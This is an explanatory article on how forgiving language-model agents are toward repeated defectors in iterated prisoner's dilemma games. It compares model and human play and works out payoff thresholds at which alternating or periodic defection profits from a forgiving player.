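# Excess forgiveness of language-model agents toward repeated defectors in iterated dilemmas

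## Repeated dilemmas and how forgiveness is measured in people and models

Excess forgiveness is the tendency of a player in a repeated game to keep cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting, more than people do in the same position or more than serves the player's own interests. Researchers look for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly by having the models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and related games. They are interested partly for practical reasons. Companies use such models as agents, systems that act on someone's behalf over many steps, in negotiation and customer service, for example, and an agent that never reacts to a broken agreement gives the other side little reason to keep the next one. The evidence conflicts. Several models from 2023 to 2025 forgave a great deal, many of those tested in 2026 punished about as strictly as the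 classic rule tit-for-tat, and one punished for longer than human players did.

### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, at the same moment and without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs come from the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
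| Player cooperates | 3 (R, reward) | 0 (S, sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | 5 (T, temptation) | 1 (P, punishment) |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0) produce this conflict. Experimenters usually also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

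Repetition changes the incentives because a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose the game continues with probability δ after every round, and the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

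Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used Axelrod's payoffs in games that ended after each round with probability 0.05, so δ was 0.95 and a game lasted 20 rounds on average. By the formulas, constant cooperation with a grim-trigger partner earns an expected 60 points, while constant defection earns 24. Against a partner who always cooperates, constant defection earns 100 and cooperation still earns 60. Defection earns less against the grim-trigger partner only because that partner punishes it, and forgiveness weakens the prospect of punishment.

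A known last round undermines it too. Singh and colleagues also ran games that both players knew would last exactly 50 rounds. A defection in round 50 can't be punished because no round follows it. A player who foresees this has no reason to cooperate in round 49 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not follow it that far. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory work, describe a collapse of cooperation near the end as the hallmark of games with a known length. This makes forgiveness harder to measure, since a defection in round 49 may be a response to the partner or to the approaching end. Most human experiments of the last two decades avoid the problem by ending the game at random.

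People cooperate more when the continuation probability δ is higher, and this effect grows with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and fitted a model of first-round choices. For one standard set of payoffs, the model predicts that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first repeated game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

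The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player decides how many of their tokens to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With four players, ten tokens each, and a pool that doubles, each token contributed returns half a token to its owner and two tokens to the group as a whole. If three players put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the three finish with 15 tokens each and the fourth with 25. Forgiveness in this game means continuing to contribute after others have held back. It is harder to identify than in a two-player game, because withholding tokens hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider, and because people tend to give less as the rounds go by and may have several reasons for doing so.

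### How a language model plays

A language model plays through text. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), each prompt starts with a fixed passage that gives the rules, the payoffs and the aim, which is to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run". A log of both players' earlier moves follows, and then a request for the next one. A program extracts the move from the model's answer, scores the round, adds it to the log and sends the updated prompt. Singh and colleagues used a similar set-up but supplied the history as a series of chat messages.

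Nothing else carries over from round to round. If the experimenter trims the log to the last ten rounds, a defection in round 3 is gone by round 14, and the model's moves from then on cannot be direct responses to it. A model that misreads who did what in the log may also cooperate after a defection it never registered, which can look like forgiveness. For this reason, Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the rules and the history as well as counting their moves.

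Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same history can lead to cooperation in one run and defection in another. Singh and colleagues therefore define a strategy as a rule that gives the probability of cooperating after each possible history. Experimenters have to repeat each game to estimate these probabilities. Fontana and colleagues ran 100 games of 100 rounds for each opponent setting.

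### One rate and what it mixes together

Three simple rules serve as reference points, of which grim trigger is the harshest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it punishes each defection once and returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it sometimes cooperates after a defection, with a fixed probability.

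The most common summary of a player's behaviour toward defectors is the forgiveness rate, written g:

g = P(player cooperates in this round | partner defected in the previous round)

An unconditional cooperator has g = 1. For generous tit-for-tat, g is the fixed probability that it cooperates after a defection. Tit-for-tat has g = 0, and so does grim trigger once the partner has defected. This is a weakness of the measure, because it gives the same score to tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperation after the partner does, and grim trigger, which never cooperates again.

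A second weakness matters more for language models. Consider a partner who cooperates once and then defects for nine rounds, and two players who meet this partner separately (C is cooperate, D is defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Player A | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
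| Player B | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C |

Each player replies to the partner's defections in rounds 2 to 9 in the following round, which gives eight replies. Players A and B each cooperate in four of them, so both have g = 0.5. With the payoffs above, both also finish on 7 points, and the partner scores 32 against each. A forgave the early defections and then stopped, while B punished the first defection but later went back to cooperating with a partner who had not cooperated since round 1. If the game goes on and each player continues as in the last four rounds, the partner earns 1 point a round against A and 5 against B. Only B's behaviour would worry someone deploying an agent, and g alone does not distinguish B from A. A generous tit-for-tat player with a forgiveness probability of one half would also have g = 0.5 on average.

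The mixture also depends on the opponent. When a partner defects at random in one round out of ten, nine in ten of its defections follow a cooperative move, so g mostly reflects the response to isolated defections. When a partner always defects, every defection after the first is a repeat. Two experiments with different opponents can therefore produce the same g while measuring rather different things.

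Studies divide the behaviour differently and use the same terms for different measures. Singh and colleagues' "forgivingness" is g, the share of the opponent's defections that the player answers with cooperation. Their "retaliation" is a defection immediately after the opponent's, so its rate over the same occasions is 1 − g and adds no information. Fontana and colleagues count retaliation only against unprovoked defections, which brings their measure closer to the response to a first offence. Their forgiveness score credits cooperation after a defection and penalises the player for continuing to defect once the opponent has returned to cooperating. That penalty separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, which g does not.

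In experimental economics, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* distinguishes leniency from forgiveness in a narrow sense. It measures leniency by how often a player still cooperates right after the partner's first defection, when both had cooperated in every earlier round. It measures forgiveness in the narrow sense among players who began cooperatively, met a defection and have just defected themselves, by how often they then return to cooperation. In the table, Player A is lenient, while Player B punishes the partner but then returns to cooperation without any sign that the partner has changed.

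### What people do

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, supplied the standard estimates of human strategies. They had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, changing partners after every game. After each round, the game continued with a probability of either one half or three quarters, and the reward for mutual cooperation took one of three values. At the middle reward, people cooperated in 18% of all rounds when the continuation probability was one half and in 59% when it was three quarters.

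Strategies are harder to identify than moves because a strategy includes responses to situations that never arose. Two people who always cooperate with each other might be playing grim trigger, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore chose six candidate rules, assumed that each person followed one apart from occasional mistakes, and estimated the mix of rules that made the observed moves most likely. Always defecting and tit-for-tat accounted for 80% of the data from experienced players. The estimated share of tit-for-tat ranged from 8% under the conditions least favourable to cooperation to 56% under the most favourable. Grim trigger's share was never statistically distinguishable from zero. Unconditional cooperators made up less than a tenth of players in five of the six conditions and about 30% in the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey compared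 these results with those from other laboratories, and found that always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together accounted for a majority of players in 15 of 17 conditions.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) dispute this picture in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reanalysed 12 experiments and concluded that people randomise. They sort players into defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both cooperating types follow "semi-grim" strategies, in which cooperation is likely after mutual cooperation, unlikely after mutual defection and somewhere in between after a mixed round. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already replied to an earlier version of the argument in their survey, reporting that five fixed rules reproduce, move for move, 84% of play in the later games that lasted more than one round. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because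 many of these games were very short and a handful of moves will fit some simple rule fairly easily. The dispute affects what a human forgiveness rate means. An average g of 0.3 may describe a typical person if people randomise, but if they follow fixed rules, it may describe nobody because it averages strict players with a few who forgive every defection.

All of this concerns games in which moves come out as the players intended. Fudenberg and colleagues studied what happens when they do not. Their 384 participants played games with a 7/8 chance of another round, and in the main conditions a computer flipped each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had flipped their own move, but never whether a partner's defection was deliberate. With one set of payoffs, in which a player paid 2 points to give the partner 8, the researchers also ran lower error rates,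 which allows a direct comparison:

| Chance that a move flips | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% |

Across the payoffs that could support cooperation, leniency ranged from 63% to 77% in games with errors. In games without errors, including data from two earlier studies, it ranged from 13% to 42%. Many participants explained afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people seem to have been lenient more for strategic reasons than out of kindness, since the lenient rules also tended to earn well where the payoffs favoured cooperation. They also tested whether the leniency came from something like generous tit-for-tat and found that most of it did not. People seemed instead to wait for a second or third defection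 before reacting, which requires a memory longer than one round. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records Camerer and colleagues' 2016 replication of the study as successful.

The top row of the table is usually the relevant one for judging language models. If the program carries out every move exactly as the model wrote it, no defection is accidental. A model that cooperates after 70% of first defections is then much more forgiving than people in the same situation, although that rate would be ordinary for people in a noisy game.

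There are other reasons to treat the human benchmark with caution. The estimates come from people who had already played several games, often dozens, whereas a model is usually given only the rules at the start of each game. Payoffs and continuation probabilities differ between studies, and Fontana and colleagues, like many others, took their human comparison from the published literature instead of testing people on the same game. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the same game with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the players could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy among people paired with people, at 40%. Among people paired with the model, it was absent, and the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%. These shares are uncertain because cooperation was so frequent that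 few games showed how players would have treated a defector. Still, they suggest that human forgiveness rates depend on whom people think they are playing.

### Two meanings of excess

Forgiveness can be excessive relative to how much people forgive or relative to what is safe. The first can be tested by having people and models play the same game and comparing how often they forgive. By the second standard, a player forgives too much when its partner earns more by defecting than by cooperating. The forgiveness rate at which this happens depends on the payoffs and the pattern of the partner's defections.

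A model could forgive twice as often as people do and still leave defection unprofitable, if people in that game hardly forgive at all. Conversely, forgiving only as often as people do may still leave a model exploitable. In the condition with payoffs of 2 and 8 and an error rate of 1/8, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that a fifth of their participants played tit-for-two-tats, a rule that defects only after two defections in a row. Without errors, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a defection from this rule. Even with errors, that partner scored higher against tit-for-two-tats in the researchers' simulations than another tit-for-two-tats player would have, at every payoff level they tested.

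## How alternating and periodic defection profit from forgiveness

Unlike tit-for-two-tats, most players sometimes retaliate after a single defection. How often they forgive determines whether an alternator, a partner who cooperates and defects in turn, profits from them. The threshold is easy to calculate for a player who, like generous tit-for-tat, always cooperates after the partner cooperates and forgives a defection with probability g. The partner is assumed to follow a fixed pattern whatever the player does. The scores and thresholds below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in any language model.

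### The price of one defection

Suppose the partner has been cooperating, defects once, and then goes back to cooperating. In the round of the defection the partner earns T instead of R, because the player has just seen cooperation and cooperates too. In the next round the player forgives with probability g, and the partner earns R as usual. With probability 1 − g the player punishes, and the partner, who is cooperating again, gets only S. After that round the player has seen cooperation once more and the episode is over. The defection therefore gains T − R and costs (1 − g)(R − S) on average. It pays when

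g > 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting once against a cooperator gains 2 points, and the expected loss from retaliation is 3(1 − g), where g is the probability that the opponent forgives. The defection therefore raises the defector's expected total when g exceeds 1/3.

A partner who defects once every k rounds, where k is at least two, averages 3 + (3g − 1)/k points a round. This is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation whenever g is above 1/3, whatever the value of k. Defecting every twentieth round is therefore profitable under the same condition as alternating, but the profit per round is a tenth as large.

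A partner who never cooperates earns T when the player forgives, which happens with probability g, and P otherwise. Its average payoff is P + g(T − P), which is more than R when g exceeds (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs.

The table gives average points per round, first for the partner and then for the player. Steady cooperation would give each of them 3.

| Forgiveness rate g | Alternator | Defector every fourth round | Constant defector |
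|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.75 and 2.75 | 1 and 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 and 2.17 | 3 and 2.58 | 2.33 and 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 3.25 and 2 | 3.13 and 2.5 | 3 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 2.25 | 5 and 0 |

At g = 1/3 the alternator gains nothing over cooperating, but the player still loses 0.83 points a round compared with mutual cooperation. The threshold removes the partner's incentive to alternate, but it does not protect the player from a partner who alternates for some other reason. Even strict tit-for-tat scores only 2.5 points a round against an alternator.

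*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) proves that a partner can always do as well as possible with one of three patterns: constant cooperation, constant defection or strict alternation. More complex strategies, such as defecting twice and then cooperating or adjusting to what the player does, can't do better, at least when both sides care about their average score over a very long game. The player's next move depends only on the partner's last one, so the partner gains nothing by responding to any other part of the history. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is best up to g = 1/3, alternation from there to g = 3/5, and constant defection above that. A partner that knows g can therefore exploit such a player by following a fixed schedule and ignoring the player's moves.

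### Discounting and other payoffs

A defection pays now and costs later, so it tempts a partner more when the game may end soon. With a continuation probability of δ, the expected cost of an isolated defection shrinks to δ(1 − g)(R − S), and both thresholds fall:

- An isolated defection pays when g > 1 − (T − R)/[δ(R − S)].
- Constant defection pays when g > 1 − (T − R)/[δ(T − P)], if the player cooperates in the first round.

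The thresholds are about 0.30 and 0.47 in the games of Singh and colleagues, where δ was 0.95, and 0.17 and 0.38 at δ = 0.8. Below δ = 2/3, an isolated defection is profitable even against tit-for-tat. δ can also represent impatience, as it does in Hu's (2025) *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, where competing websites decide in each period whether to manipulate a search engine's rankings.

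The two formulas differ in one term, which is the payoff a partner loses when punished. A partner who has gone back to cooperating loses R − S, and one who is still defecting loses T − P. The smaller loss gives the lower threshold, and the player is safe only if its forgiveness stays below that threshold.

R − S is smaller than T − P in Axelrod's game but larger in the game that Anwar and Georgalos took from an earlier human experiment, where T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. In that game, a defection gains only 7 points, while punishment lowers a cooperating partner's score by 30 and a defecting partner's by 20. Without discounting, an isolated defection is profitable when g is above 0.77, and constant defection is profitable when g is above 0.65.

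Against a player who forgives half of all defections, an alternator in Axelrod's game averages 3.25 points, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the player averages 2. In the other game, the alternator averages 26 points and a constant defector 27, both less than the 30 they would get by cooperating. The same forgiveness therefore makes alternating better than cooperating only in Axelrod's game. In the other game, it remains safe at the continuation probability of 0.8 that Anwar and Georgalos used, though the margin is thin because the lower limit drops to 0.56.

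Payoffs vary this much even within single studies of language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table lists two of these versions alongside Axelrod's payoffs, those of Anwar and Georgalos, and the game from Fudenberg and colleagues in which a player gives up 2 points so that the partner gains 8.

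| T, R, P, S | Isolated defection pays above | Constant defection pays above | Lower of the two at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.40 | none (pays at any g) |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 8, 6, 0, −2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 37, 30, 17, 0 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

With a temptation payoff of 6, any forgiveness makes an isolated defection profitable. Affonso also used a version with a temptation of 7, in which two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each, more than they would get by cooperating, so alternation there is hardly exploitation. Affonso computes each model's rate of cooperation after a defection by pooling all opponents and all ten of the study's cooperation games. A pooled rate of 0.4, for example, would be harmless in some of those games but would make defection profitable in others, so it can't show whether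 a model is exploitable.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' game without errors, people forgave 42% of first defections. At that game's continuation probability of 7/8, an isolated defection would benefit the defector only if more than 71% of such defections were forgiven. A model that forgave 60% would be more forgiving than people were, but a defector would still not gain from an isolated defection against it.

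### The optimum for generous tit-for-tat

Forgiveness brings a player closer to exploitation, but some generosity helps when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two then take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points each. Generous tit-for-tat breaks this cycle because it forgives each defection with probability g. At g = 1/3, the cycle lasts three rounds on average, counting the mistake itself. More forgiveness would end it sooner, so a player who expects mistakes wants the highest g that is still safe.

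Per Molander worked out that level in 1985. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives the formula in a form equivalent to this one:

g* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

These are the two undiscounted thresholds from above, and the optimum is the lower one, which is 1/3 with Axelrod's payoffs and 0.65 with those of Anwar and Georgalos. Glynatsi and colleagues reach the same expression by asking which players sustain full cooperation without giving anyone a reason to deviate. Among players who always return cooperation and consider only the previous round, these are the ones whose forgiveness does not exceed g*.

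Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that selection can produce this level without anyone calculating it. Their simulation, described in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, began with 99 random strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. They added a near copy of tit-for-tat, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Strategies that scored well became more common. After a very long time, the near copy declined and generous tit-for-tat drove out all the others.

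The formula depends on the conditions of the model, although it is sometimes taken as a general recommendation for how forgiving an agent should be. It assumes a very long game, and a shorter one lowers the limit, as the last column of the table shows. It also assumes that mistakes happen. Most experiments with language models have no such mistakes, which removes the main benefit of generosity but not the risk.

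### Players who watch the defection rate

So far the player has responded only to the partner's last move, but a language model may instead respond to the overall record in its log. Suppose a player cooperates as long as the partner has defected in no more than 30% of past rounds, and defects otherwise. A partner can then cooperate for seven rounds, defect for three, and repeat. The partner's defection rate reaches 30% at the end of each cycle but never exceeds it, so the player always cooperates. With Axelrod's payoffs, the partner averages 3.6 points per round and the player 2.1.

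More generally, if the player tolerates a share t of defections, the partner can earn close to R + t(T − R) per round and leave the player with about R − t(R − S). One of Affonso's scripted opponents, "soft majority", tolerates defections in this way, cooperating if the other side has cooperated more than half the time. A partner who defects in just under half of the rounds would earn nearly 4 points per round, while soft majority would earn about 1.5.

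The forgiveness rate g is misleading for such a player. Against the seven-and-three partner, the player forgives every defection, including three in a row, so g = 1. Against a constant defector, it punishes from the second round onward, so g = 0. An experiment with only constant defectors would make the player look strict. This may matter for real models, since Fontana and colleagues found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgiving toward random opponents that defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. A partner that defected on a schedule could have stayed under that level and profited, though this is a conjecture.

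The weakness comes from the sharp cutoff, not from counting defections. Glynatsi and colleagues also study players who count the partner's defections over the last n rounds, in games where cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b. They find that full cooperation is stable if the player's probability of cooperating falls by at least c/(nb) for each defection in memory. With a cost of 2, a benefit of 8 and a memory of ten rounds, the minimum drop is 2.5 percentage points per defection. This small drop is enough to remove the gain from defecting because it lasts for ten rounds and takes an expected 0.2 points from the partner in each, which adds up to the 2 points that the defection saved. The player could still cooperate up to 92.5% of the time with a partner who has three defections in memory, and the partner would gain nothing from those defections.

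A player who wants to defect as much as its partner will tolerate has to know the partner's limit. *Hypothetical Minds*, a 2024 paper on language-model agents in multiplayer games, discusses a scripted partner that overlooks one defection and punishes permanently after the second. The paper notes that defecting once against this partner would raise a player's score, but that a newcomer can't tell it from a partner that punishes permanently after the first defection, so cooperating is better in practice.

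With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.95, someone who alternates from the first round expects about 20 points more than by cooperating if the other player is using tit-for-two-tats. If the other player is using grim trigger, the first defection loses them 36 points. Alternating is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of tit-for-two-tats is above roughly 64%. This uncertainty gives people some protection. A widely available language model probably gets less, because anyone can measure its tolerance in practice games first.

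### Tests on language models

No published experiment seems to have made an alternator or a periodic defector its main test of a language model. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) includes an alternator, but only as one of many entrants in its tournaments. Other studies tend to use the same few opponents. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.2 and three other models in ten-round games against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation, constant defection and a random player. Affonso's 13 scripted opponents for cooperation games include several unusual ones, such as one that plays the opposite of the other player's last move, but the only alternating script is for coordination games.

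A random player that defects half the time has the same overall defection rate as an alternator and is the closest common substitute, though not a very close one. An alternator defects only after cooperating, whereas half of the random player's defections follow another defection. The random player also has no pattern to detect. Detecting the pattern matters because an alternator does not respond to punishment, so the best reply is to always defect, which earns 3 points a round, compared with 2.5 for tit-for-tat and 1.5 for constant cooperation.

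*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) provides some evidence on detection. Das and Dube ran 250 games of thirty rounds each, in which a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played against five scripted opponents and saw only the last ten rounds. They repeatedly probed the model as it reasoned to find which type of opponent it thought it was facing. Against the random player, its final identification was right only about a quarter of the time, yet it gave the best move, defection, an average probability of 0.87. Das and Dube attribute this to a general preference for defecting under uncertainty.

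The same preference hurt the model against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections accumulated in the log, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector and kept retaliating. A model with this habit would probably do well against an alternator, whether or not it noticed the pattern, but Das and Dube did not include one.

The closest evidence to measured exploitation comes from partners that learned how to play. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, each to maximise its own score, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. The agents became greedy in all three and could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that the researchers ran at low reasoning effort and judged too cooperative. This is stronger evidence of a practical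 problem than any calculated score, although it concerns one model at one setting. It also provides little evidence about defection schedules, because the training pushed agents toward plain defection.

Piche and colleagues then trained other agents with a method that accounts for how the opponent learns. They froze one of these agents and trained a self-interested agent against it, but the self-interested agent failed to exploit it. In principle this is a harder test than playing against any scripted alternator, because a learning agent can try many patterns and keep whichever scores well.

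## Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random defectors

The claim that language models are "nicer than humans" comes from the title Fontana and colleagues chose in June 2024, when they had tested only Meta's Llama 2. They later added Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and found that Llama 3 forgave very little. They kept the title but made the abstract more cautious. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that the models cooperate at least as much as a typical person, with large differences between models. The United Nations cited the study in its 2025 Human Development Report, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Data Science Lab Study on AI Cooperation* (2025). All three models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

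### Opponents that do not respond

In each round of the main experiment, the opponent cooperated with a fixed probability α, regardless of the model's moves. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1. They used Axelrod's payoffs and told the model in the prompt that the game would last 100 rounds.

As with an alternator, the best reply to such an opponent is to defect every time. Constant cooperation earns 3α points a round and constant defection earns 1 + 4α, or 2.1 and 3.8 points at α = 0.7. The prompt did not mention that the opponent was random, so a model could only infer this from the log. The experiment therefore measures how models react to different rates of defection, but it can't show whether their forgiveness would help repair cooperation with a partner who reciprocates.

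Before the main games, Fontana and colleagues checked whether the models understood the prompt. They ran three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time. In every round they asked about the rules (the lowest possible payoff, for example), the history (what player A did in round 5) and the totals (a player's points so far). The models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did so only after the researchers added the totals of moves and points to the log in the prompt, because it often made mistakes when it had to add them up itself. These checks make it unlikely that the models badly misunderstood the game, although occasional misreadings may still have looked like forgiveness.

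Two details of the final prompt may have affected the results. The prompt included counts of the opponent's cooperations and defections in the rounds shown, which made the defection rate easy to see. The models also had to give their move before explaining it. Asking Llama 2 to think step by step did not improve its answers to the comprehension questions.

### How much of the game the models saw

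To decide how many past rounds to show the model, the researchers also tested Llama 2 against an opponent that always defected. Llama 2 stopped cooperating after about five to ten rounds, whether it saw the whole history or only the last ten rounds. With the last ten rounds, it kept defecting until the end. With the whole history, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time.

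Llama 2 showed the most extreme forgiveness in the study. By calculation, a constant defector would earn 5 points a round against it in the second half of the game, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 preferred positive-sounding options and made poor use of long prompts, but they tested neither explanation.

They then used the ten-round log in all the main games, on the grounds that defection is the only logical answer to a constant defector. This is a reasonable way to test how a model plays when it can follow the game. But because they chose a setting in which Llama 2 was strict toward constant defectors, the main results leave out its worst failure. An agent in practical use might well see its whole history.

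The length of the log made little difference to the other two models. Llama 3 kept defecting. GPT-3.5 moved toward defection much more slowly and settled at about 20% cooperation. Every move after the first follows a defection in these games, so its forgiveness rate g is about 0.2. A constant defector would then average 1.8 points a round, much less than from mutual cooperation.

### The four scores

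Fontana and colleagues describe each model's play with several scores, of which four bear on forgiveness:

- Nice = 1 if the player is not the first to defect in a game, and 0 otherwise
- Forgiving = forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties)
- Retaliatory = reactions / provocations
- Troublemaking = uncalled defections / occasions to provoke

The score penalizes an agent for continuing to defect after its opponent has returned to cooperating, but the formula does not define what counts as a forgiven defection. If only cooperation in the next round counts, tit-for-tat scores 0, the same as grim trigger. But Fontana and colleagues list tit-for-tat as a forgiving strategy, so they presumably also count a later return to cooperation.

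An uncalled defection is one that comes in the first round or follows the other side's cooperation. An uncalled defection by the opponent is a provocation, and the player reacts to it by defecting in the next round. An occasion to provoke is any round after the opponent has cooperated.

The names can mislead. Suppose an opponent defects only in round 3. A grim-trigger player then defects from round 4 to the end. Its defections from round 5 onward count as troublemaking because each follows a cooperative move, although the player is still punishing the defection in round 3.

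Niceness, which means never defecting first, is a much harder test against some opponents than others. An opponent that defects half the time will first defect in round 2 on average, so a player has little chance to defect before it does. Against an opponent that never defects, a nice player has to cooperate for all 100 rounds. The models did this in about half of their games. Even that record is consistent with rare defection, because a player who defected by accident in only 0.7% of rounds would also fail about half the time.

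### Cooperation at different defection rates

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that defected in 60% or more of rounds. Its cooperation rose most steeply as the opponent's defection rate fell from 40% to 30%, and below 30% it played much like an unconditional cooperator. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and did not always cooperate even with one that never defected.

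A single forgiveness rate does not easily explain Llama 2's pattern. If a player responds only to the opponent's last move, its cooperation rate rises linearly with the opponent's. The table compares two such players with a third that cooperates as long as the last ten rounds contain no more than three defections. All values are calculated, and those for the third player exclude the opening rounds, when the history is still short.

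| Opponent's defection rate | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 60% | 67% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Tolerates three defections in ten | 5% | 17% | 38% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The third player's cooperation is close to zero at a defection rate of 60% and rises fastest as the rate falls from 40% to 30%, like Llama 2's. Llama 2 may have used the tally of defections in its prompt in roughly this way, though many other rules would give a similar curve. It was stricter than tit-for-tat toward hostile opponents and lenient only toward opponents that defected fairly rarely.

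Fontana and colleagues instead estimated which known strategies best explained the moves, and concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 switched from grim trigger to unconditional cooperation as the opponent became more cooperative. But they did not consider any strategy that tolerates a certain number of defections. A player using one such strategy throughout would look like grim trigger against a hostile opponent and like an unconditional cooperator against a mild one, so the apparent switch may come from the choice of candidate strategies.

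The often-quoted 30% is also only approximate. It describes the range of defection rates in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and seldom retaliated. The estimated strategies changed at a defection rate of around 40%, and GPT-3.5 began to cooperate more when the opponent still defected in almost 80% of rounds. The study also did not test an opponent that defected every fourth round, so the half point a round that such an opponent could gain from unconditional forgiveness has been calculated but not observed.

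Llama 3, by contrast, cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds with the one that never did. Its play most closely matched grim trigger at every defection rate. "Unforgiving" seems a better description of this behaviour than "exploitative", the term Fontana and colleagues use. The opponent that always cooperated was the easiest to exploit, yet Llama 3 mostly cooperated with it for 3 points a round when defecting would have earned 5. Against the random opponents, being unforgiving also earned more points than being forgiving.

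The results for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 changed little when the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They could not repeat this check for Llama 2, which showed the sharpest shift toward forgiveness, because the service they had used to run it withdrew access in May 2024.

### Were they nicer than people?

Fontana and colleagues based their comparison with humans mainly on the experiments of Dal Bó and Fréchette and on Romero and Rosokha (2017), *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Participants in both played against other people, so none faced an opponent that defected at random with a fixed probability.

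The horizons also differed. The human games ended at random, after an average of two or four rounds in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment and 20 in Romero and Rosokha's, whereas the models' games had a known length of 100 rounds. Human experiments with a known last round would have been closer in this respect. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed such experiments in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that initial cooperation depends significantly on the parameters of the game, so a comparison would need to match those parameters closely too.

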